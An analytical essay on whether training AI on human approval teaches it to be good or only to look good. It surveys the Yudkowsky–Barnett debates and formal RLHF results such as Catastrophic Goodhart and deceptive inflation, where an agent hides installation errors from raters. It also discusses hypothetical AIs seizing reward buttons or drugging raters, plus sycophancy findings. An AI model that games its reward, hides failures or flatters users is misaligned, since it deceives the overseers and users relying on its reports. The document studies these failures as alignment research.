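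The same commenter asked a language model about the tiny molecular smiley and reported that it gave the right answer. Someone replied that Yudkowsky would have predicted this, because a system rewarded for answers that raters like will give the correct answer about smileys if raters like that answer. The rejoinder was that a system can't reliably produce what raters like without learning a good deal about what people want. Yudkowsky had argued in his essay that examples would fail to convey this kind of concept. I think the rejoinder is fair, but the question was a weak test of how the model handles new cases, because the essay and years of discussion about it are on the public internet.

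### Loosemore and the literal machine

Some years after Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself, Richard Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* developed the charge into a general attack on such scenarios. One target was the psychologist Gary Marcus's scenario in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore observed that most people would take this proposal as a sign of insanity if it came from a person, and he asked why a machine could propose it and still be considered superintelligent.

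Loosemore's remedy for the smiley machine was checking code, which compares the machine's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this in 2011 and thought it an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore thought this was cheating. He wrote that a machine that has to check with its programmers before acting would have to ask them about the rewiring first.

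The two men were describing different designs. Loosemore's machine follows a rule that it must get permission, while Yudkowsky's tries to increase a quantity, satisfaction. Loosemore's answer works for his design if the machine correctly recognises which plans need permission and what counts as getting it. RLHF is closer to Yudkowsky's design, because training increases a score for approval. Developers can add permission rules to the finished product, but the training itself has no step for getting permission.

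Loosemore had a better point about literalness. He thought the frightening scenarios assumed an AI that stores its goals as logical statements and treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He contrasted this with systems in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy most of a large number of weak constraints. He argued that such a system would take account of context, and that no single badly worded goal could control its behavior. He said no system of the logical kind had reached human-level intelligence, while he counted about seven billion people as working examples of the other kind.

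Language models are neural networks, and they resemble his second kind much more than his first. They use context and seldom interpret a request in an absurdly literal way. But the tank network was a neural network too. Sensitivity to context makes overly literal interpretations less likely, but it doesn't settle which features of the context a network has learned to rely on.

### Barnett's claim about GPT-4

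In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a system capable enough to argue about in detail. Later that year, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that because of GPT-4, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should now think that giving machines good goals is easier than they had believed.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligent machine to misunderstand people. His argument concerned what Yudkowsky had called value identification, the problem of supplying a function that rates how good any outcome is. A machine's understanding of human values isn't enough to solve this problem, since the machine might lie or stay silent when asked. GPT-4 does answer, in text that anyone can read, and Barnett thought its moral judgments approached those of an average person. He expected that developers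 could soon ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its replies as the function's output. Getting a powerful machine to adopt that function as its goal would remain a separate problem.

As an example of what MIRI used to fear, Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague there. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a pretty realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future models to fail at tasks like filling the cauldron. He also said he might bet that they would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do.

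Part of what Barnett described is now common practice, since Constitutional AI uses a model's judgments as the training signal. One participant in the debate noted that the reward model in RLHF is similar, because it inherits whatever the pretrained language model has learned about human values.

### Knowing and caring

In the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to "predict what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He wrote that the hard part was shaping what a machine prefers, and that the complexity of human values matters because nobody has a reliable way to put anything into a machine's preferences, and complicated things are harder and more dangerous to put in than simple ones.

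Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim Barnett hadn't made. He accepted another participant's summary of the dispute as reasonably accurate. According to that summary, MIRI argues that human values are a small target that training won't hit by chance, while Barnett argues that a very short piece of code can now point to roughly the right target by calling GPT and asking it what is good.

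This drew the objection that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. That program is short too, and nobody thinks it solves anything. Barnett's defenders said the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone would know nothing about the decision and would think more slowly than the machine, whereas a language model built into the machine could share everything the machine knows. I find this persuasive about the quality of the advice, but it doesn't explain why the machine would follow it.

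The two disputed what MIRI had believed partly because it bears on whether machines would grasp human concepts before becoming superintelligent. One commenter told Yudkowsky that he had clearly expected them to do so only at superintelligence or very slightly before, too late to make use of it. There is some evidence for this, since in 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early.

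Yudkowsky didn't think the new order of events helped much. He considered the success of deep learning very bad news, because people can't see how such systems reach their answers. He considered the central place of language models only slightly good news. He also wanted to give a machine goals such as having little impact on the world, and said these were not in the training data because people don't have such values. A commenter pointed out that people do write about them.

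Yudkowsky's 2008 essay gives some support to Barnett's reading. He wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning the problem of conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good" that no training data could fully mark out. That sounds like a worry about whether an AI would know the concept. But in Hibbard's design the recogniser would have supplied the machine's values, so conveying the concept would also have instilled it. In language models the two are separate. GPT-4 is good evidence that training can convey the everyday concept of "good", but much weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would pursue.

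Barnett restated his case in 2024, arguing that if developers had a function that reliably valued outcomes, they could connect it directly to a machine and would only have to get the machine to care about it. Yudkowsky replied that the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, a machine that investigates what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to press the button. This is his earlier objection about machines seizing the signal, and better knowledge of human values does not prevent that. Barnett thought that supervisors could stay in control, because judging work is usually easier than producing it and they could use AI tools without goals of their own to help them judge.

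Others doubted that anyone could tell whether current systems care about human preferences or only know what they are. One asked what knowledge of a model's inner workings could justify the confident claim that it predicts human preferences but doesn't share them. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly agreed with MIRI, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the difficulty was making powerful systems care robustly, so that their caring would generalise correctly, not merely towards winning approval, and would hold up under much stronger optimisation. He said he would change his mind if there were models that users couldn't trick into ignoring their guardrails, even without extra filters on inputs and outputs.

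Some of the disagreement comes from the word "values", which can mean what people say when asked, or what they would conclude after long reflection with better information. Barnett meant roughly the first. Raters in RLHF also supply the first kind, one answer at a time. Soares said that the hard part was always finding concepts that stay good when a machine pursues them with all its power, rather than knowing to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He predicted that the next models, if developers trained them only on text from before 1990, would not come up with proposals like Yudkowsky's, under which a superintelligence works out what people would want if they knew more. He granted that this would test the relevant ability only indirectly.

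### Ordinary faces and the highest-scoring face

A dispute about faces also depends on how hard a machine optimizes for a concept. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, cited image generators as evidence that learning a complicated human concept is easier than Yudkowsky supposed. Nobody can write down a definition of a face, but the programs learned to draw faces with nothing important missing. She suggested that machines might learn human values the same way. Soares asked what the programs would produce if someone requested the most face-like thing possible.

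Whether an image generator seems to have learned the intended concept depends on which of its two networks one tests. One network turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the other, the discriminator, judges whether a picture is real. A commenter set the random numbers to zero, the most probable point in the distribution they are drawn from, and got a normal face. Another commenter predicted that searching for the picture the discriminator scores highest would give something at least as strange as the images from DeepDream, an early program that altered pictures to strengthen a classifier's response, but said they had not tried it.

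Soares's defenders said the relevant comparison was the search for high-scoring outputs. They argued that someone who wants an excellent essay, rather than a typical one, needs a measure of quality that stays accurate while somebody searches hard for essays that score well on it, and that a generator that draws ordinary faces is no evidence that such a measure exists. Their opponents answered that nobody makes good pictures by maximising a classifier's score. They said that working programs combine a model of what pictures are usually like with a classifier that steers it towards the wanted kind, and that a machine could make plans the same way.

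RLHF is a steered generator of this sort, and β, which sets the penalty for drift, determines how strong the steering is. Halving β can take the system from something like drawing a typical face to something like searching for the highest-scoring one. Suppose the starting model gives a bizarre answer once in a million times and an ordinary answer otherwise, and the reward model mistakenly scores the bizarre one 10 points higher. By Lambert's formula, the ideal trained model gives the bizarre answer about 2% of the time when β is 1 and 99.8% of the time when β is 0.5.

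A critic of the steering approach added that it protects people only when good results are already fairly typical. He predicted that if developers trained an image generator on every kind of picture except faces and then steered it towards faces, it would produce nightmarish faces or none at all. The approach does protect people when a chatbot explains how to descale a kettle, because good answers are typical. But a plan for something no one has done before has no typical good examples to start from, so the developers would have to weaken the penalty or accept a conventional plan.

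### Whether ratings teach "be good" or "look good"

Even mild steering pushes a model towards whatever the ratings actually measure. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that developers have more control over what a model learns than Yudkowsky allowed. Yudkowsky often compared training with evolution, which shaped people to seek nourishing food and ended up with people who love ice cream. Pope replied that people seek out ice cream because the brain's reward circuits respond when they eat it, and that the taste would never develop without this reward. He concluded that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions.

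A critic asked whether Pope's advice amounted to telling developers to use the true reward function. Our ancestors would have eaten the same available foods whether they had a taste for nourishing food or for anything sweet and fatty, and the examples used to train AI can likewise fit both the intended concept and a different one. Pope had acknowledged that the task wasn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions that they don't know in exact detail. He also said that a training process isn't an enemy trying to trick its designers. The critic agreed, but replied that training still searches for whatever scores well on the reward it has, and that this search can find a flaw in the reward without any hostility.

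With RLHF, the flaws may come from the raters. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, Yudkowsky wrote that people who rate answers make regular, predictable errors. The best explanation of their ratings therefore also predicts those errors, so a system that learns perfectly from the ratings learns a faulty description of what people want.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers and choose wrongly in 30, each time preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A learner could assume that raters pick the better answer and treat the 30 as random slips, but it would then need about 194 bits to record which choices were slips. It could instead assume that raters pick whatever seems better to them, which predicts all 1,000 choices. If the learner prefers the shortest full explanation, it will choose "seems better" unless that takes at least 194 bits more to describe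 than "is better".

The extra description is probably short for a model that has read most of what people have written about overconfidence and persuasion. Pretraining is the best answer to the molecular smiley, but it also makes pleasing a rater as easy to learn as giving a good answer. Real networks only loosely favor the shortest explanation, and real raters' errors are less regular than those in the example, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect but little about its size.

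*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a written dialogue in which Eli asks why a slightly wrong measure should be fatal. His partner answers that a measure that is a little wrong everywhere would be fine, but human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. Ratings of happiness already disagree with one another in daily life. For example, a visitor may spend 95% of a day at a theme park in queues, but the queues make up perhaps 30% of the memory.

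Eli suggests giving a machine a trillion examples of happy situations, from picnics to reading on a rainy day. He thinks so many examples might determine every feature that matters, even if the concept stays fuzzy at the edges. His partner agrees that the machine would form a roughly human concept of happiness, and thinks it could do so without any labels. But he expects the machine to end up aiming for high ratings, because that earns more reward whenever happiness and high ratings differ during training. Once it is out in the world with more power, it might lock the raters into suits that hold their thumbs up, or fill the database with approving entries.

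The best point in the exchange is Eli's objection that training would severely penalise a machine for putting simulated people in such suits, so it should learn that this is very bad. His partner replies that the machine might instead learn to avoid this only because the real people watching the simulation would mark it down. Outside the simulation, with the real raters in the suits, that reason would no longer apply.

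Eli then works out that his hope depends on the machine generalising by a particular amount. From penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing people, it has to learn that it must not violate people's bodies at all. If it learns less than that, it will find some method of harm that nobody thought to penalise. If it generalises further, and treats every penalty as a fact about what raters mark down, the penalties no longer protect people either. He thinks the middle lesson is the more natural one early in training, before a system can model its raters in detail. This seems plausible for a language model, which starts with a great deal of human writing about harm, but nobody in the dialogue offers evidence for it. His partner's story also assumes a machine that plans towards a goal, which the models that write chatbot answers may or may not do.

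### Approval as a motive

Yudkowsky and Soares put the pessimistic case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that the drives a system acquires will be only loosely and unpredictably related to what its training rewarded. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay in reply, doubts their starting point. It argues that models need to grasp helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early, because developers begin with a vast amount of human writing. The essay grants that a system can know what these words mean without being motivated by them, but its point about timing is sound against any view in which a system learns human concepts only after its goals are fixed.

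Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to make AI safe, shares much of the pessimism but thinks pessimists should explain why people aren't ruthless. His own explanation, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, is a human drive he calls Approval Reward. We feel good when someone paying attention to us seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. The effect extends to times when we are alone and only imagine what a friend or a hero would think. He suggests that someone saving up for a car is enduring hardship for a later benefit but also feels proud of the plan now, and may be telling friends about it.

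Byrnes's account counts against Hibbard's hope that a machine rewarded for people's happy expressions would come to love them. Byrnes argues that if an engineer quietly presses a reward button each time a robot follows the rules, the robot will acquire something more like a "desire to be noticed following the rules" than pride in following them, and with it a readiness to deceive. The button responds only to what the engineer sees, whereas the human drive responds to our own thoughts and plans, so a person who considers cheating can feel ashamed before doing anything.

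On this account a reward model is a button, since it scores the finished answer and has no access to why the model wrote it. But language models learn from an enormous number of people who do have Approval Reward, and Byrnes accepts that they show some of the behaviour that goes with it. Optimists find this hopeful, while pessimists say the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models grow more powerful. Byrnes says he doesn't know who is right, and he doesn't expect language models to develop into human-level AI. He does expect agents built mainly on reinforcement learning to reach that level, and he is more confident that they will have no such drive unless programmers write it into the reward, which nobody yet knows how to do.

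Successfully copying the drive into an AI would give it more than kindness. Byrnes writes that in people the drive produces pride in following social norms when nobody is watching, as well as status-seeking, credit-seeking and blame avoidance.

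## Mathematical results on optimising an imperfect measure of approval

Several researchers have formalised the worry that training an AI on approval teaches it to look good rather than be good, and have proved results from their mathematical models. RLHF meets some of the assumptions behind these proofs much better than others.

In the simplest case, approval equals quality plus persuasiveness. Suppose the two vary independently across the answers a model might give, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. About one answer in 430 then has an approval of 4 or more. An answer with an approval of exactly 4 has an expected quality of 2 and an expected persuasiveness of 2, because the two vary equally. If persuasiveness instead had a variance of 9, the expected quality would be only 4 × 1/(1 + 9), or 0.4.

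Training with a penalty for drift splits the gain between quality and persuasiveness in the same way. The ideal trained model averages 2 on both when β is 0.5 and 10 on both when β is 0.1. Users get answers that are more persuasive than their quality warrants, but the answers also keep improving as β falls. So whether optimising an imperfect measure of approval does harm depends on how large its errors can get and whether they are independent of quality.

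### Rare but very large errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true quality plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They found that whether the penalty for drift can keep such errors from doing damage depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. With a bell curve, they become rare extremely quickly. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

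Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds x is 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed. One answer in a billion has an error above 1,000, and the average error of those answers is 1,500. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 15 points of average reward with a drift of about 0.15. A model that instead gives answers with errors above a million, once in every 100,000 answers, also gains about 15 points, but its drift is only about 0.0003. If the errors followed a bell curve with variance 1, a gain of 15 points would require a drift of at least 112.

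Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while drifting arbitrarily little from the starting model. If quality itself is not heavy-tailed, that model's average quality is no better than the starting model's, because nearly all of its answers are unchanged and its high reward comes from a few absurd ones. If instead the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as engineers weaken the penalty on drift.

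The bad result shows that such models exist, not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and drift would grow together, which could still allow quality to improve. They worry more about engineers adjusting β to hold drift near a fixed target, because a model can then raise its reward by making its rare errors more extreme and stay near the target by letting quality slip. Capping the reward prevents the problem but also hides real differences between very good outcomes.

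They also tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed. When Llama 7B-chat wrote 16,000 short answers and the reward model Starling 7B scored them, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores, but a model that gave the best of these 1% of the time would drift by more than 13 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. This is decent evidence that these particular reward models don't have the problem, although nobody can search all of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

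The assumption of independence is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. OpenAI had already found that true quality fell as training optimised a learned reward, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues show that dependence can undo the good result even when errors are light-tailed. Suppose the reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly right but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers with lucky errors, so stronger selection never yields answers much better than mediocre.

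*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with only three possible answers. Their qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting model gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 60% quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. Suppose that the feature scores 1 in the rare third answer and 0 in the others, which makes the rewards 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. On the two common answers, the reward ranks quality correctly. The ideal trained model then behaves as follows:

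| β | Good answer | Fair answer | Rare bad answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 14% | about 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Moderate training helps because it mostly moves the model from the fair answer to the good one, but strong training makes the model worse than it was at the start. A developer who checked the model only after moderate training would see an improvement and might reasonably conclude that more training would improve it further.

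### Rewarding only part of what people value

The reward in these examples measures quality with some error, but a reward can also leave out things people care about, as approval does when raters cannot notice them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine that changes the world to increase a fixed reward covering only some of the attributes people value. Resources in their model are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

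Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers reward only those two. Suppose that the system starts with 1 for each rewarded attribute and 7 for each of the others, a total value of 16. As it shifts resources to the rewarded attributes, all four reach 5 and the total rises to 20, the best possible. But the reward keeps rising until the rewarded attributes are at about 7.1 each and the others are at 0. By then the total has fallen to 14.1.

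Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value, since the machine could otherwise trade what is left for a little more reward. They also show that the resulting loss is arbitrarily large if, roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or very bad, and at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are usually enough to meet the first requirement. In the content example, an attribute can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

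RLHF doesn't match this mathematical model closely. A rater's overall judgment covers many attributes at once, and the penalty for drift stops training well before the process would finish. But some qualities people value in an answer, such as whether a citation exists or whether advice will still look sensible in a year, may have almost no effect on a rater with a minute to decide. An answer also has limited length and attention, which an AI can devote to what raters notice.

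The same model also gives two conditions under which optimisation goes well. The first is that the machine leaves the attributes missing from the reward as they are, so any gain in reward is a real gain. The penalty for drift is a rough version of this, but it limits changes in the probability of text, and a small change in wording can matter a great deal to the reader. The second condition, which supports the defenders of RLHF, is that people update the reward regularly. The theorem is that every round improves matters if people always reward the attributes that currently matter most to them and the machine changes things slowly compared with how often they update the reward.

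It depends on three conditions, though. The machine must not waste resources. Without that assumption, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once, because it might sacrifice a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in reward. People must also remain able to change the reward, and they must see the actual state of the world before choosing the next reward, whereas raters often see much less.

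### Raters who see only part of what happened

When ChatGPT searches the web before answering, users can click thumbs up without seeing the pages it read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what happened. Their rater forms a belief about what probably happened from the available observations, then prefers the option with the higher expected value under that belief. The formula for comparisons is otherwise the same as in ordinary RLHF. Lang and colleagues also assume that comparisons are unlimited and that what happened fully determines what the rater observes. They call their assumption about the rater optimistic, since real people are less consistent.

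Under these assumptions, the best policy according to RLHF (a policy is a way of behaving) is the one that looks best to the rater, and this can differ from the policy that is best. To describe the difference, Lang and colleagues measure how much the rater overestimates a policy's results on average, and how much the rater underestimates them. They then define two failures by comparison with the truly best policy:

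- Deceptive inflation: the rater overestimates the results more, and the policy looks better.
- Overjustification: the rater underestimates the results less, but the results are worse.

In an interview with Daniel Filan (*RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*), Emmons, who worked on the paper, illustrates both with a child told to clean the house. The child inflates the result by sweeping dirt under the couch, and overjustifies by repeatedly carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it while they try to watch television.

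Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one, the preferred policy shows at least one of these failures. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The preferred policy has a higher apparent value than the optimal one but a lower true value, so this difference is larger for it. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger than the optimal policy's, its average underestimate smaller, or both.

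The worked example has an AI agent that installs software and a rater who sees only the agent's log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent can then stop or try to install a second package, which adds 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. It can also run the second installation with a setting that hides error messages, but a hidden failure is 1 point worse for the user than an open one. If the second package doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

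Suppose the installation works half the time, and the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean success or a hidden failure. An open failure is worth −4 in total. A success is worth 1 and a hidden failure −5, so the rater values a silent log at −2 on average. Hiding a failure therefore makes the outcome look 2 points better when it is actually 1 point worse. The table compares this case with one in which the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

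| What the agent does | Real value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Looks worth | Real value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Looks worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries, and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries, and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case RLHF favours hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation. Honest logging would look better only to a rater who was more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure. In the second case the rater is that suspicious, and the suspicion leads RLHF to favour an installation that will probably fail, because the agent has no other way to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification.

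Emmons says the definition is meant to cover behaviour that training finds by trial and error, whether or not the agent understands the rater. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly would not make such mistakes, but no real rater meets both conditions. The theorem also applies to direct preference optimisation.

Filan raised doubts about the definitions. Because they compare an agent with the truly best policy, an agent could count as deceptive merely for informing people less well than an ideal agent would. He also thought overjustification might be worthwhile, since a developer worried about what an AI system is doing may want it to spend some effort on being visible. That seems right, and it suggests that the mathematical definition of overjustification counts as a failure some behaviour that a cautious developer would accept. This doesn't affect the case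 against deceptive inflation.

### Modelling what raters believe

One possible repair is to interpret the feedback in light of what the rater believed. If a rater approves because they think the installation succeeded, the training should reward successful installations, not logs that show no errors. Lang and colleagues tested this on their examples, using simulated raters and giving the program the raters' exact beliefs. In three of four settings, this method found the truly best policy and ordinary RLHF didn't.

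It still hid errors in the 50% case, for a more basic reason than a bad model of the rater. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched error messages off, so the rater's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A learner could assign a very high value to success with errors hidden and a low value to success with errors shown, and still predict every choice correctly. This resembles Yudkowsky's point that examples don't fully determine a concept, except that here even unlimited examples wouldn't settle which values are right. Lang and colleagues describe exactly when this ambiguity remains. They prove that when there is none, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about what the rater values.

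Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, drop the unrealistic assumption that people hold probabilities over every possible course of events. They instead represent a belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. This also covers a rater who sees everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof they can't follow. Lang and Forré mention an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered in front of the ball, and viewers who thought it had grasped the ball approved. If the training process took account of what these viewers believed, it could credit their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

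Suppose a rater values proofs for being correct and clear, and gives 3 points to one that seems both and 1 point to one that seems clear but wrong. Correctness must then be worth 2 points and clarity 1, even if the first proof was actually wrong. But if every clear proof seems correct to this rater and every unclear one seems wrong, the scores determine only the sum of the two values. Lang and Forré prove that the scores fully determine the values when the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can actually occur.

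To use the method, developers must know a lot, including which features people think in, what they believe in each case, and which features are really present. If developers could already tell which proofs were correct, they would need raters' opinions less. Lang and Forré show that the model of beliefs doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is rich enough to represent the rater's actual beliefs. They suggest building it from the internal features of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and leaves this proposal for others to test.

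### Results on agreement, promises and means to an end

*Catastrophic Goodhart* and *When Your AIs Deceive You* say little about flattery, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of when training on preferences makes a model agree with users more. A simple version follows from the formula for the ideal trained model: agreement increases if, among the answers the starting model already gives, those that agree with the user tend to earn more reward. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every disagreeing one. With β at 0.5, the trained model agrees about 64% of the time. The paper proposes a correction that considers only models that agree no more than the starting model, and chooses the one closest to the normally trained model, as measured by KL divergence. This stops training from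 adding flattery but doesn't remove any that the starting model already had.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and claims that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because a choice between two answers can't convey everything the rater's judgment is based on. The paper argues for this claim but doesn't prove it, and the claim seems too strong, since comparisons from people who knew the right answer would contain different information.

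*The Compliance Gap* (2026) considers a reward that depends only on a model's text when the user cares only about what the model does. Such a reward can't distinguish a model that promises to run the tests after every change, and does so, from one that only promises. According to the paper's theorem, models will promise more than they deliver, but this relies heavily on an assumption that training favours helpful-sounding words. Without that assumption, the reward would favour neither model.

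Rewarding steps towards a goal can also keep an agent from reaching it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent that reaches its real goal earns a large reward once and then earns nothing for a long time. If it also earns one-twentieth as much for each moment it spends at a halfway point, it earns the most by staying there forever. Raters who enjoy signs of progress could make a similar mistake by rewarding them. However, the example assumes an agent that runs indefinitely, which is more like Hibbard's machine than a chatbot that writes one answer and stops.

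### What an optimum does and doesn't predict

Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons and sincere, consistent raters, RLHF can give its highest score to a policy that misleads the raters. Defenders of RLHF therefore can't rely on the number of comparisons alone.

Training may not reach such a policy, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model actually produces. With InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, an answer that the starting model gives once in a billion times would almost certainly never have appeared, whatever its reward. That makes the extreme case of rare, enormous errors less worrying for models trained this way. But a model may well try hiding an error message early in training, because programmers often do this in the code it has read, and flattery is even more common.

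The theorems also give almost no idea of how quickly the loss grows as training gets stronger. A loss that can become "arbitrarily large" in the limit may be negligible at the strength of training that developers use. In the example of the three answers, with β at 0.1, the rare bad answer had already become more common, but average quality had improved. To find out how far a real system has moved towards a large loss, developers have to measure true quality separately from approval during training.

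## Experiments that optimised a learned model of human reactions

The experiment closest to Hibbard's proposal used real smiles. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) filmed people's faces while they looked at a computer program's sketches, then adjusted the program so that its sketches would make people smile more and frown less. They argued, much as Hibbard had, that an AI motivated by people's visible satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests.

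The program was Sketch RNN, a neural network that two members of the team had already built and trained on a large collection of people's doodles. It turns a list of 128 numbers into pen strokes, so a random list gives a random sketch of, say, a cat. According to software that reads facial expressions, the seven people in a pilot looked more content and amused at sketches they rated highly, and sadder or more concentrated at sketches they rated poorly. The strongest of these correlations was 0.58, so no single expression accounted for more than about a third of the variation in the ratings.

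Next, 28 people looked at 334 sketches on a web page that recorded their expressions. One network learned to predict from a sketch's 128 numbers how pleased its viewers would look. A second network learned to alter a random list of such numbers so that the first would predict a better reaction. The method worked even with fewer than 70 sketches of each kind of object to learn from. The program, now trained to get smiles, drew more realistic rhinoceroses and gave cats whiskers and larger, smiling faces. In a blind comparison, 79 people preferred the adjusted program's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times. Other viewers looked more amused and less sad at the new sketches.

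The optimisation was very light. The team collected reactions for training only once, did no reinforcement learning, and changed only the numbers that went into Sketch RNN. They also limited how far those numbers could move, so every output was still a doodle. The experiment shows that a recogniser of smiles can improve a program a little, but the program had no chance to go badly wrong.

The smiles themselves caused more problems than the networks did, and even a perfect smile recogniser would have reproduced those problems. People smiled at the idea of a computer drawing or at their own face in the webcam picture, and one viewer beamed at a scribble. People also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen.

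Other researchers have used faces to train robots and game-playing agents. In 2016, a robot language tutor used children's expressions and engagement as its reward. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers recorded 498 people who pressed keys to tell an agent how well it was doing. They built a model that predicts those judgments from people's faces, and tested whether an agent could learn from the predictions alone. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) maps facial features directly to a reward, without first naming the expression, and treats tone of voice and head gestures as the same kind of feedback. These studies tested whether an agent can learn a task from people's reactions at all, not what a capable agent would do to get more smiles.

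### Pushing a reward model until people disagree

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran the harder test with text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They had raters choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, collected about 65,000 such comparisons, and fitted a reward model to them. They then trained a language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. They took the penalty from a 2019 paper by Jaques and colleagues on people's implicit preferences in conversation.

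The reward model predicted human preferences well, both for summaries like those it had learned from and for some that were rather different. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the ones the Reddit users had written 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate those summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues tested the larger of two reward models on summaries of news articles, which it had not been trained on, it agreed with a rater 66.5% of the time. Two raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Its scores also depended on meaning. Given a correct summary and a version with the people's roles swapped, it scored the correct one higher in 97% of cases.

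Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimise against an earlier version of the reward model before it failed. They trained a series of language models against it, varying the penalty for drift, and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased further, raters' preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions, until the two were anti-correlated.

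A 28-year-old in San Jose had written that he would like to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with a profane demand for a change of policy, followed by "pls". Its other summaries used almost the same template, whether the post was about a broken fridge or a girlfriend who kept talking to her ex. The model had drifted from the starting model by about 250 on the KL measure. For a 48-token summary, roughly the longest the task allowed, that means it made each token about 180 times as likely, on average, as the starting model did.

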